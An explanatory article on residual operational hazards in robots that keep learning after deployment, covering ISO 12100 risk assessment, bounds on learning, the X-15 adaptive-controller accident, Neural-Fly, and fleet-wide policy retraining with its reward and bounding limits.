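# Residual operational hazards in robots that learn after deployment, and whether bounded learning reduces them

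## What counts as a residual hazard, and what bounding a robot's learning means

Learning after deployment is any change in a robot's behaviour in service that comes from its own experience. Examples include an aircraft controller that retunes itself in flight and a warehouse arm that alters its grip after a week of dropped parcels. The change may be in the stored parameters of the robot's policy, the learned function that turns what it senses into what it does, or only in the history the policy uses to choose its next action. Such learning helps a robot cope with conditions its designers did not foresee, but it can also lead to behaviour their safety analysis never covered. Engineers have responded with bounded learning, which limits how far the policy may change, what actions it may take, or when robots may run a changed version.

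### Hazard, risk and operating envelope

The vocabulary comes mostly from ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general standard for designing safe machinery. Harm means physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes these definitions from the existing standard, and ISO (2025) keeps them in a draft revision.

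When a robot arm moves parcels from a conveyor to a bench where a person packs them, its moving forearm is a hazard because it can strike the packer. It remains a hazard even if the arm moves so slowly that the risk is tiny. ISO also counts hazards that appear unexpectedly, such as crushing after an unintended start-up, and most of the problems with learning robots are of this kind.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the designer has applied protective measures, and it is never zero. ISO separately counts the risk that remains after the user has added measures too. A residual operational hazard is one that appears or persists in service even though the designers did their analysis and applied the measures it called for. The operating envelope is the set of states and conditions within which somebody has judged the robot safe.

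He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, put residual risk into a formula:

Residual risk = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π)

Here x is a scenario, meaning a sequence of events, and f(x) equals 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. P gives the probability of each scenario, which depends on φ, the dynamics of the robot, and π, the dynamics of its surroundings. The result is a failure rate. In this form it ignores severity, so a bruise and a death count the same. Because the rate depends on both φ and π, a figure computed for one pair may not hold for another.

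### The ordinary order of a risk assessment

A designer who follows ISO 12100 starts by defining the machine's limits, which are the closest thing in the standard to an operating envelope. Use limits cover who will work near the machine, what training they will have, and what misuse is reasonably foreseeable. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it. Time limits cover the life of its parts, and other limits cover the materials it handles, temperature, light and moisture. For the parcel arm, these might be boxes of up to ten kilograms, a dry indoor hall, one trained packer at the bench, and new gripper pads every six months.

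Next the designer identifies the hazards in each task over the whole life of the machine. These tasks include packing, clearing a jam, cleaning the gripper and teaching the arm a new motion. For each hazardous situation, the designer then estimates the risk from the severity and probability of harm. The probability depends on how long people are exposed, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether a person could get out of the way. The packer stands within reach all shift, the arm drops perhaps one box in a thousand, and a person can usually step back from a slow arm.

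If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in three steps, taken in a set order. First, the designer tries to design the hazard out, for example with a lighter forearm or a motor too weak to crush a hand. Second, the designer adds safeguards against the remaining hazards, such as a scanner that stops the arm when somebody leans in. Third, the designer puts warnings in the handbook and on the machine. ISO puts design first because safeguards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. After each step, the designer checks whether the measure has introduced new hazards and repeats the process if necessary.

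Much of this assessment depends on the robot's policy as well as its hardware. The policy affects how often boxes fall, how fast the forearm passes the bench and what path the elbow takes. The assessment therefore applies in the warehouse only if the robot behaves there as it did in the designer's analysis. That is a reasonable assumption for a conventional machine, but not for a learning robot, which is designed to change its behaviour after deployment.

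### When behaviour becomes final

*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) is an early account of the problem in robotic co-workers, factory robots that share a workspace with people and learn new tasks by watching someone demonstrate them. The paper examines a draft ISO specification for collaborative robots, TS 15066, which required the hardware, software, workplace and task description to be finished before deployment. The draft was based on the assumption that experts can predict and counter all hazardous conditions in advance. But a person who teaches a robot on the factory floor chooses the task after the experts have finished their assessment.

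A safe demonstration also does not show that the motion a robot learns from it will be safe. Eder and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human example. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and structure were different, so an assessor who had approved the human motion would not have assessed the motion the robot used.

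They conclude that an adaptive system's behaviour becomes final at deployment rather than at design, and that at least part of certification has to move to deployment as well. If a robot goes on learning for years after deployment, its behaviour isn't final until it stops learning.

Their proposed remedy comes from the computer scientist John Rushby, who in 2007 called it "just-in-time" certification. If a system's behaviour were fixed, an assessor would compare it with safety requirements written beforehand. If a computer can make this comparison, it doesn't have to be made at design time. Engineers can encode the requirements as a formal model or protocol and derive from it a monitor that continuously checks the running system and blocks any behaviour that would break a requirement. This makes checking computationally easier, because the monitor needs to check only the behaviour the robot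 is currently adopting, while a design-time proof must cover the enormous number of ways a learning robot could behave.

Eder and colleagues propose this to complement design-time assessment, not replace it, and their position paper includes no experiments. However well the monitor is engineered, somebody must also write the requirements first. A monitor derived from "stay below this speed near a person" will stop a fast swing, but it will do nothing about a heavy box left balanced on the edge of the bench unless someone wrote a requirement that covers it.

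Standards writers have been slow to address machine learning. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2021), a national copy of an ISO technical report, states that machine learning "has not been a subject of machinery safety until now". That report, ISO (2021), covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits. It excludes the harder cases, where learning is designed to go beyond those limits with unpredictable effects. The draft revision of ISO 12100 adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to its list of reasons why a machine may malfunction, which also includes power disturbances and damaged floors. The German standards body's entry for the revision, DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), still lists it as a draft in July 2026, open for public comment until mid-September.

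It is a little odd to class this as a malfunction, because an arm whose policy drifts exactly as its learning rule prescribes has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, fits better. It treats adaptation through learning as one of the changes to expect in operation and calls for evidence that the system responds safely to those changes.

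### Six routes from learning to a new hazard

The parcel arm can acquire hazards that its designers never listed in at least six ways.

1. It tries untested actions. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards and penalties, has to perform bad actions as well as good ones to tell them apart, as Eder and colleagues point out, and the packer may be standing there when the arm tries a bad one.
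2. It reaches states that nobody analysed. The arm finds that it can pick faster by reaching around the conveyor, and its elbow now sweeps through an aisle that the assessment treated as clear.
3. Its reward omits a harm. If the reward counts only parcels moved, slowing down near a hand is a pure loss.
4. It loses earlier safe behaviour. After a month of nothing but small cartons, training has overwritten the gentle grip that the arm once used for glass bottles.
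5. Its safeguards fit an older policy. Engineers set the scanner's stopping distance for last year's approach speed, and the arm now comes in faster.
6. People expect the old behaviour. The packer has learned to reach into the box when the arm draws back, and one day the arm draws back only to adjust its grip.

The sixth route can occur without any fault in the robot. Eder and colleagues argue that people read purpose into anything that moves and form expectations of it that only experience can revise. If an arm's behaviour changes overnight, some of the packer's experience with it becomes misleading.

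Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the third and fourth routes directly on hardware in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained a policy in simulation to steer two joints of an industrial arm towards four targets and hold the arm at each one, varying the simulated joints widely to make the policy robust. Then they let the policy continue learning on the real arm, one target at a time, with ten updates per target and ten attempts per update. An attempt ended early if a joint reached a preset rotation limit, and each such stop counted as a safety cost.

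When the continued learning optimised only the reward, which measured closeness to the target, the reward rose slightly, but the arm also learned to speed up, overshot the targets and ran into its joint limits. Further training did not fix this. When the learning also optimised safety cost, the arm stayed within its limits on average. But with nothing to keep it near its original policy, it overfitted to the current target, and each time the target changed it had to start again from a much worse position than the other versions did. The arm moved at no more than 20 degrees per second, so no one was in danger, but the mechanism does not depend on speed.

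### Bounds on change, on action and on release

Josifovski and colleagues also tried a bound on change. They added a penalty to the quantity that learning minimises:

L(ρ) = L_task(ρ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (ρᵢ − ρ̃ᵢ)²

The ρᵢ are the policy's current parameters and the ρ̃ᵢ are their values at the end of simulation. Each Fᵢ estimates how much the original policy's choice of actions depends on parameter i, so the penalty limits changes to the parameters that mattered most and lets the others change more freely. The constant λ sets how closely the new policy is held to the old one. The arm adapted more slowly with both this penalty and the safety cost, but only this version beat the original policy on all four targets taken together.

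The version with the penalty but no safety cost stayed close to the original policy and still ran into the joint limits. A bound on change preserves what the old policy did well, but it does not add a safety cost to a reward that lacks one. The bound is also soft, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, and a small change in parameters can still cause a large movement of the elbow.

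A bound on action restricts what reaches the motors but leaves the policy free to change. The simplest example is the speed cap in the same experiment, which applies no matter what the policy proposes. A more elaborate form is the safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a constraint with the nearest permitted one. Another is the backup controller, which is simpler and better verified than the learned policy and takes over when that policy approaches the edge of the operating envelope. Bounds of this kind can work against the first and third routes because they don't depend on the policy being good. Like Rushby's monitor, however, they enforce only the constraints that someone has written down.

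A bound on release lets a robot keep learning but controls when what it has learned is put into use. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which the robot's recorded experience is used for training, and the resulting candidate parameters must be validated before release. The test that a changed policy has to pass is called a release gate. Eder and colleagues had earlier suggested something similar, with both the learning and a first safety assessment taking place in a virtual workplace. They identified the need for a sufficiently accurate model of the people in that workplace as a difficulty.

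A release gate that tests a robot only when its parameters change would miss changes in behaviour that come from its memory. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can store records or skills in memory and reuse them later without updating its parameters. For example, if the parcel arm keeps a log of grips that worked and checks it before each pick, it may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, even with the same parameters.

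The three bounds affect the packer's expectations only by making changes smaller or rarer. To address those expectations directly, Eder and colleagues look to communication. For example, a robot with a head and eyes should look towards the source of a danger, because people will expect it to.

### The hazards of a robot that does not learn

Freezing the policy is not necessarily safe, because the robot and its surroundings keep changing. Joints wear, lighting changes with the season, and temperature affects how motors behave. Josifovski and colleagues write that a fixed policy "contradicts the reality that system parameters inevitably change over time". In the notation of He and colleagues, freezing the policy does not freeze φ, which includes the worn gearbox, and has no effect on π. If the parcel arm's pads lose their grip and the warehouse switches to glossier boxes, an unchanged policy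 can start dropping parcels on people's feet.

The experiment gives this view some support. The frozen policy, which went straight from simulation to the real arm, ran into joint limits on some of the targets. In a second task, grasping a box on a stand, it succeeded in 20% of real attempts and incurred some collision cost. After bounded adaptation, the success rate was 60% and the collision cost was zero. These percentages are rough because they come from one arm and one box position over five training runs. The experiment also tested adaptation to the gap between simulation and reality, not to years of wear. The method's developers acknowledge that it assumes changes stay within the range covered in simulation and cannot yet detect when they do not.

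He and colleagues go further and expect learning itself to reduce residual risk. They argue that design and formal proof can deal with common scenarios, which leaves the rare ones. A robot that keeps learning from the rare unsafe events it meets, without forgetting what it already knew, should become safer with each one. This is plausible, and it is how aviation and most other safety-critical industries improve, but it is still an expectation rather than a measured result. The chief obstacle, which they describe themselves, is that when failures are rarer than one in a million, there is very little to learn from and the learning signal becomes extremely noisy.

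They also hold that a single update can change a system so much that its safety must be proved again after each one, and they know of no effective solution to this in practical use. They cite a tolerable failure rate of one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Under the statistical bound they give, N independent trials without a failure give confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that the failure rate is below ε. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the parcel arm would need about 30,000 picks in a row without a failure, which would take about fifty hours at ten picks a minute. He and colleagues propose shortening such tests with sampling methods that concentrate on the dangerous cases. Without these methods, an arm that updates its policy every night would replace each policy before the test of it was finished.

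## Aircraft controllers that adapt in flight, from the X-15 to Neural-Fly

In December 1961 NASA and the US Air Force began flying the third of three X-15 experimental rocket planes with a controller that adjusted itself in flight. The aircraft made 65 flights with this controller and broke up on the last one, killing the pilot. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the accident as the first and only one in aerospace to involve the loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

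The accident is a hard test for bounded learning because the controller adjusted only one main number for each axis of rotation, and each number had a fixed maximum and minimum.

### How the X-15's controller set its own gain

A B-52 bomber dropped the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The X-15 then climbed above nearly all of the atmosphere and glided back to land, on average about twelve minutes after the drop. Its tail surfaces steered by pushing against air, so the same movement had almost no effect at the top of the climb and a large effect lower down. To keep the aircraft's response the same throughout the flight, a controller had to move the surfaces much farther in thin air than in thick air.

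The number that governs this is the gain, which is how many degrees the surface moves for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. In the other two X-15s the pilot selected it. The third had the MH-96, a controller from Minneapolis Honeywell that found the gain for itself. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how:

1. The pilot's stick requested a rate of rotation, and a simple model worked out how the aircraft ought to respond, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
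2. The controller compared that response with the measured rotation, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the surfaces.
3. A device called the gain changer raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, which meant that the control loop was on the verge of instability. It then tried to hold the gain there, at what engineers call the critical gain.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain changer as

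y = |G δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the amplitude of oscillation that the designers tolerated. The system lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. It did not need tables of the aircraft's aerodynamics, so it was quick to design.

Pilots rated the X-15 with the MH-96 adaptive controller about the same as the other two X-15s in thick air and better in thin air, especially on re-entry, where the MH-96 damped out oscillations before the air pressure built up. On a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers altered the aerodynamics enough to make the aircraft uncontrollable without help. In 65 flights, NASA counted only two persistent failures that affected the system's performance.

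The weak point was the assumption that the gain could safely rise when no oscillation was detected in this band. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that this could leave the gain either too low or too high. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some of the frequencies that the filter passes, so any of them could push the gain down when nothing was unstable. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that should have shown up, and the gain then climbed past the critical value. The control loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators could drive them, after which it sustained itself.

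Thompson and Welsh write that a gain away from the critical value was "the rule rather than the exception", though pilots seldom noticed. On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same pair of tail surfaces for pitch and roll. With the pitch gain at its maximum, a modest pitch command had used up all their movement, leaving none for roll.

The fixed maximum gain did not prevent this because it suited thin air, where the control surfaces had little effect. Lower down, the same gain was far above critical. Slack in the mechanical linkage made the descent worse. The loop did not respond until a disturbance was big enough to take up the slack, so the gain stayed at its maximum as the air thickened. A limit on a learned number can be reasonable for the operating envelope as a whole and still allow values that are dangerous in part of it.

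The controller also removed warnings familiar to pilots. It corrected automatically for changes in trim and airspeed, and Thompson and Welsh report that the aircraft felt completely solid until control was lost. They attribute this to the way the stick commanded rotation rates rather than to adaptation itself.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

The pilot, Major Michael Adams, had a full programme of manoeuvres and experiments, with a planned peak altitude of about 250,000 feet. The times below are measured from the drop and follow the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later NASA review by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

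| Minutes and seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet, an experiment in the right wingtip pod starts to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system. |
| 1:21 | Adams reports malfunction lights for the flight-data computer and instruments. |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | He rocks the wings as planned, but too far, and the nose begins a slow drift to the right. |
| 2:21 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, the parts of the controller that resist unwanted rotation. |
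| 2:44 | Ground control tells him he is over the top at about 261,000 feet. |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small steering rockets with the left-hand stick. |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin. |
| 4:23 | After three turns the aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive at 45 degrees. |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 goes into a self-sustaining oscillation and drives the surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. |
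| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up. |

The arcing came from a commercial motor that drove a measuring probe. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so engineers assumed it was safe at any altitude. They did not know that the motor contained a high-voltage component, which arced in thin air. The MH-96 was supposed to be electrically isolated, but according to Thompson and Welsh, noise from the arcing reached its gain changer, repeatedly drove the gains below the critical level and slowed their return.

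Adams's main attitude display had two modes, and he had switched it to the one pilots rarely used. Barshi and colleagues think he responded to it as if it were in the usual mode. He did not correct the drift. The procedure also required him to switch off the MH-96 when he took over the steering rockets, but he seems to have forgotten. Ground control, whose data had turned erratic a minute into the flight, kept telling him he looked good.

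### What adaptation contributed to the loss

Adaptation did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues say the underlying cause was management's failure to require environmental tests of experimental equipment, and the more immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false data. They believe the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when there were clear signs of malfunction. The original Air Force and NASA inquiry speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, but the later review found no evidence that this affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

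The review lists the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain only as a contributing factor. Yet it also concludes that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that switching the controller off would probably have prevented them. In NASA's slightly different 1971 account, nothing damped the motions left over from the spin because the controller was saturated, and they continued until they overloaded the structure. In both accounts, the adaptive controller was the last in the series of causes that led to the breakup. We cannot know whether Adams could otherwise have pulled out of an inverted dive at nearly five times the speed of sound, but he had already recovered from the spin.

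Two features of this are relevant to any robot that adapts in service. First, the fault that upset the adaptation came from equipment that nobody regarded as critical to flight. Second, the only protection against a badly adapted gain at that moment was a pilot who had to remember to disconnect the controller. A modern backup controller would take over automatically.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 to see whether a single failure could produce the same sequence. Eighty seconds into the simulated flight, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80%. The nose drifted, and the drift paused at about 15 degrees near the peak of the flight. The aircraft then left its planned path and spun while the gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They argue that the sudden loss of effectiveness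 made the aircraft behave too differently from what the MH-96 was designed to handle, so no gain available to the controller could have compensated.

They then gave the simulated aircraft a modern adaptive controller and applied the same failure. This controller starts from a conventional one with gains worked out for many flight conditions, and adapts only to restore the behaviour the aircraft would have without the fault. It also calculates how much of the current error comes from the control surfaces reaching their limits, and does not adapt to that part. The simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) develops the design further, using the same kind of stability proof.

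Leaving out the saturation error is a good idea because it addresses a real weakness of the MH-96. But Dydek and colleagues also claim that with today's controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely, which a simulation of one failure cannot support. They may also have simulated the wrong failure. They state that no flight-recorded data from the crash was available, yet Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight that included the pitch gain. That record points to electrical noise in the gain changer rather than a weakened tail surface. In addition, the modern controller accounts for how far a surface can move, but in the accident the surfaces were at the limit of how fast they could move.

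In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) combined simulation with mathematical analysis, using reconstructed flight data. Orr later told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation. His team found it with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper technique from the early twentieth century for predicting when a nonlinear control system will oscillate. The risk of missing an oscillation in simulation is also a concern for adaptive controllers, because simulation is the usual way to test a learned policy.

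### Kurd and Kelly's criteria for neural networks

Engineers could at least say what too much gain in the MH-96 would do, because a gain has a plain physical meaning, which a weight in a neural network usually lacks. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly of the University of York asked what somebody would have to show before using such a network where a failure could hurt people. At the time, safety-critical industries largely confined neural networks to giving advice, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more.

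They proposed four criteria for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use:

- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it for which engineers have identified and dealt with all the hazards.
- Its observable behaviour stays predictable and repeatable while it learns, so that new learning does not spoil a response that was previously correct.
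- It tolerates faulty inputs, either by detecting and suppressing them or by staying in a safe state.
- It produces no hazardous output, whatever the quality of its input. A hazardous output is one outside a specified set or target function.

Of Kurd and Kelly's criteria, the one on predictable behaviour applies to learning in service. They allow such learning but ask for assurance that it respects behavioural constraints derived from a hazard analysis, and that a network adapting to a changing environment retains what it has already learned. They also mention the simpler option of letting a network learn only during development. This keeps the safety argument valid because the network does not change after deployment, but they give it as an example of a restriction that could reduce performance too much.

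The MH-96 would have done badly on the criterion for faulty inputs, since electrical noise was enough to change its gains. How it would have done on the criterion for hazardous outputs is less clear. Kurd and Kelly suggest monitoring or bounding outputs, but during the final oscillation each position of the tail surfaces could be permissible on its own. The danger came from how quickly the surfaces moved between positions, so a specified set of safe outputs has to cover rates and sequences as well as single values.

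Kurd and Kelly's paper sets out criteria and possible arguments but does not test a network against them. The criteria are demanding because an engineer would need to see inside the network to show that all the hazards of even part of its function are under control. Kurd and Kelly accept that testing from outside would not be enough. They hoped that modular networks, with parts that match recognisable functions, would make this analysis easier.

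### A single adaptive gain on an F/A-18

NASA's controller for the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, is much closer to the MH-96 than to a neural network. It is a conventional controller with fixed gains, plus a component that adjusts its overall response. NASA says this component raises performance when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and reduces the response when it detects undesirable frequencies. The conventional controller handles ordinary conditions. The designers kept the algorithm simple and tied it directly to classical stability margins, the standard measures of how close a control loop is to oscillating.

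In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow pitching motion. The aircraft flew more than a hundred rocket-like trajectories in normal and extreme conditions. These flights gave the engineers experience with the real software in a real aircraft, though only with an imitation of the rocket's motion. NASA commissioned its review of the X-15 accident in parallel with the flights, and says the new design mitigates the shortfalls the review identified.

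### Neural-Fly: learn the features first, adapt a few coefficients in flight

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) offers a way to use a neural network while letting very little of it change in the air. The task is to keep a small drone on its path in strong, changing wind. The method depends on two observations. The ways in which air can push on a given drone are much the same in every wind, and what differs from one wind to another can be described with a few numbers. In symbols, the unknown force on the drone is

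f ≈ φ(x) a

where x is the drone's state, φ(x) is a set of features computed by a neural network, and a is a short list of coefficients that depends on the wind.

The network learns φ before the flight from only 12 minutes of flight data. The training method, domain adversarially invariant meta-learning, is meant to produce features that apply in every wind, leaving the coefficients a to capture whatever is specific to one wind. In flight the features stay frozen, and a composite adaptation law updates only the coefficients. A composite law corrects its estimates using both the gap between predicted and measured behaviour and the vehicle's distance from its intended path.

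Neural-Fly's developers claim that the method is exponentially stable, meaning that errors shrink at least as fast as a decaying exponential, and they derive robustness guarantees from this stability. This puts them in a much better position than the MH-96's designers. But a guarantee about how errors shrink does not ensure that the drone will avoid hitting a wall.

In a Caltech wind tunnel, with winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than state-of-the-art nonlinear and adaptive controllers achieved. This result measures precision, which helps safety when a drone flies close to obstacles, but it does not measure how often the drone fails.

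Freezing the features protects against forgetting, since a month of calm weather can change the coefficients but cannot overwrite what the network learned about gales. It also leaves the engineers with far fewer numbers to monitor. But it does not cap the correction, because a large enough coefficient can turn a harmless feature into a large force. Motor limits could matter too, as actuator limits did on the X-15. If countering a gust takes more thrust than the rotors can produce, the drone goes off its path for a reason unrelated to the coefficients, but an update law that responds to path errors could still change them.

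Neural-Fly also had only the wind to learn, since the physics of flight supplies most of the model. Many robots in current research use much larger networks that turn camera images into movement. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what limits such networks on board robots, gives the example of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. It needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, close to or beyond what a typical on-board computer can spare. The survey is mainly about running these networks reliably rather than adapting them, but it lists the gradual drift of calibration and state estimates as one of eight barriers to long deployments, and it favours designs that separate fast control from slower reasoning. A handful of coefficients could plausibly correct drift in the fast layer. They are much less likely to help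 when the slower layer misinterprets camera images, because no small set of numbers is known to describe that kind of error the way a few coefficients describe wind.

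## Robot fleets that retrain on their own experience

Neural-Fly adjusts a few coefficients on one drone. Some robot makers now retrain much larger vision-language-action models (VLAs) while a whole fleet is using them. A failure that might occur once a year on one robot occurs every few days in a fleet of a hundred, so the model has far more failures to learn from. But every robot runs the same policy, so any bad behavior it learns can appear on all of them.

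*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fleet, in which sixteen two-armed AgiBot robots shared one policy for eight tasks. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, a freezer and a cooler. The other twelve brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes, with three robots assigned to each task. These longer tasks take three to five minutes, and some involve hot water, slicing and glassware.

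### From one attempt to sixteen robots

The fleet learns in a continuous loop:

1. Each robot attempts its task with the current policy, which plans about one second of movement at a time. A person watching can take over if the robot needs correcting.
2. The attempt ends in success, failure or a time-out, and the robot uploads the whole recording with its outcome.
3. A central computer trains the policy on a mixture of new and old recordings, in roughly equal parts. The old ones amount to 652 hours and include expert demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies, and "play", in which people deliberately explored ways of failing.
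4. After every 50 training steps the computer sends the updated policy to all the robots, which load it before their next attempt.

Wang and colleagues timed an eight-hour run in which a recording typically reached the training computer in 41 seconds and a new policy typically reached a robot in 38. If an update made the policy grip glasses harder, all sixteen robots could do so within about five minutes, as each finished its current task. The published procedure includes no test of the new policy before the robots run it.

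While the fleet is working, training changes only the part of the network that generates movements, and the part that interprets images and language stays frozen. This resembles Neural-Fly's frozen features, but the trainable part here has about 300 million parameters, far too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

### What the 95% success rate measures

Wang and colleagues compared their method with plain imitation of human demonstrations and with two other ways of learning after deployment. HG-DAgger has people take over when the robot goes wrong and trains the policy to imitate what works. RECAP, from *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy and repeats. Each method that learned after deployment had four hours with the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours of new experience.

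| Method | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Learning while Deploying, old recordings only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Learning while Deploying, with new fleet experience | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The fleet's own experience clearly helped, mostly on the long tasks. But the 0.95, reported as an average success rate of 95%, combines two kinds of score. Grocery tasks were scored as either success or failure, while trained evaluators scored each step of the long tasks, giving 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a minor imperfection or one retry, and 0 for a failure. A six-step job with one retry scores about 0.92, so an average of 0.91 could mean a small slip in nearly every run.

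The average score can also rise while performance on one task gets worse. HG-DAgger raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.85, but its score for brewing tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. If the robot had become worse at keeping hot water in the cup, it could have become more dangerous despite the higher average.

Wang and colleagues measured success and the time each task took. They give no data on injuries, breakages, contact forces or near misses, and they say their method does not explicitly model execution safety. More success probably removes some hazards, such as hot water spilling when a robot misses the cup. The experiment can't show how many hazards it removes, or whether the learning adds others.

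### A reward that counts only finishing

The reward is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. It is discounted by a factor of 0.9999 per control step, at 30 steps per second, so a success three minutes away is worth about 0.58 now, and one five minutes away about 0.41. The score therefore depends only on whether the robot succeeds and how soon.

The robots became faster, finishing the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than with the policy trained on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fewer hesitations and retries, which is plausible. But moving an arm faster past someone's face would earn the same reward, and the paper does not report arm speeds.

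Suppose a robot can set a teapot down carefully, or save two seconds by letting it knock against a cup and chip the rim. Both attempts end with tea served, but the careless one gets a slightly higher reward. Every failure gets 0, whether the robot runs out of time with everything intact or smashes the pot. When time is nearly up, a violent last attempt might earn a reward, and at worst it gets the same 0 as running out of time.

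The way the system estimates value adds to this. For each situation, it looks at how well the actions already tried there turned out and takes a figure from the upper part of the range rather than the middle. During fleet learning, this is usually between the 60th and 90th percentiles, with a lower percentile when the estimates are more uncertain. This helps the policy learn from rare successes. With a more conventional estimate, the score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78. But the higher figure barely changes when a few actions turn out very badly, and those are the actions that matter for a hazard analysis.

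A person can step in before the teapot hits the cup, but stepping in does not itself create a penalty. The system stores the person's corrective movements like any others and scores them by how the attempt ended. If the robot then serves the tea, the attempt still earns a reward of 1, and some of the credit can pass back to the movement that made the correction necessary. The policy gains an example of a better movement, but it could also learn that attempts with a swinging teapot usually succeed. The reward counts against the original movement only if the attempt fails.

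### How far the policy may move from the old one

The method limits how far learning can pull the policy away from its starting point. Training aims at a new policy of this form:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here s is what the robot senses along with its instruction, and a is an action, about a second of movement. π_old(a | s) is the probability that the old policy would choose that action, and Q(s, a) is the estimated value of choosing it. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller constant λ lets the new policy move further from the old one, toward actions with higher estimated value.

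Take an invented case in which the robot can reach for a glass carefully or rashly. The old policy is rash with probability 0.01, and the estimated value of the rash reach is higher by 1. Then

π_new(rash) = 0.01 · exp(1/λ) / (0.01 · exp(1/λ) + 0.99)

With λ = 1, the probability of the rash reach rises from 0.01 to about 0.03. With λ = 0.2, it rises to about 0.60, so the robot usually makes the rash reach. Only λ differs between the two cases, so calling such a policy "bounded" means little without stating λ and the scale of the values.

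Wang and colleagues used λ = 2, which is fairly strict for their reward. Because an attempt earns 0 or 1, accurate values can't differ by more than 1, and no action can become more than about 1.65 times as likely as it was. The probability of the rash reach would rise from 0.01 to about 0.016. But a fleet takes many actions. Sixty robot-hours contain about 216,000 one-second movements, so a dangerous movement with a probability of one in 10,000 would occur about 22 times under the old policy and up to 36 times under the new one. These figures assume that the estimated values are accurate and that the trained network matches the formula, which it only approximates in practice.

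The choice of old policy matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues used a fixed copy of the policy trained on human demonstrations. If they had measured each update against the latest version instead, small changes could have added up. In the invented case with λ = 1, if the rash reach kept its advantage, its probability would rise to 0.60 after five rounds and above 0.99 after ten, even though every round stayed within the limit.

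A soft limit of this kind makes large, sudden changes in behaviour less likely. In theory it also excludes any action that the old policy would never take, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. But policies that generate movements from random noise, as this one does, seldom give a physically possible movement a probability of exactly zero, so the robot could still make almost any movement if that movement's value were high enough. Like the penalty that Josifovski and colleagues used, the limit takes no account of harm, so if the demonstrations included gripping glasses too hard, staying close to the old policy preserves that habit. And if learning takes the robot into situations that no demonstrator faced, the old policy's choices there are guesses, so staying close to them offers little protection.

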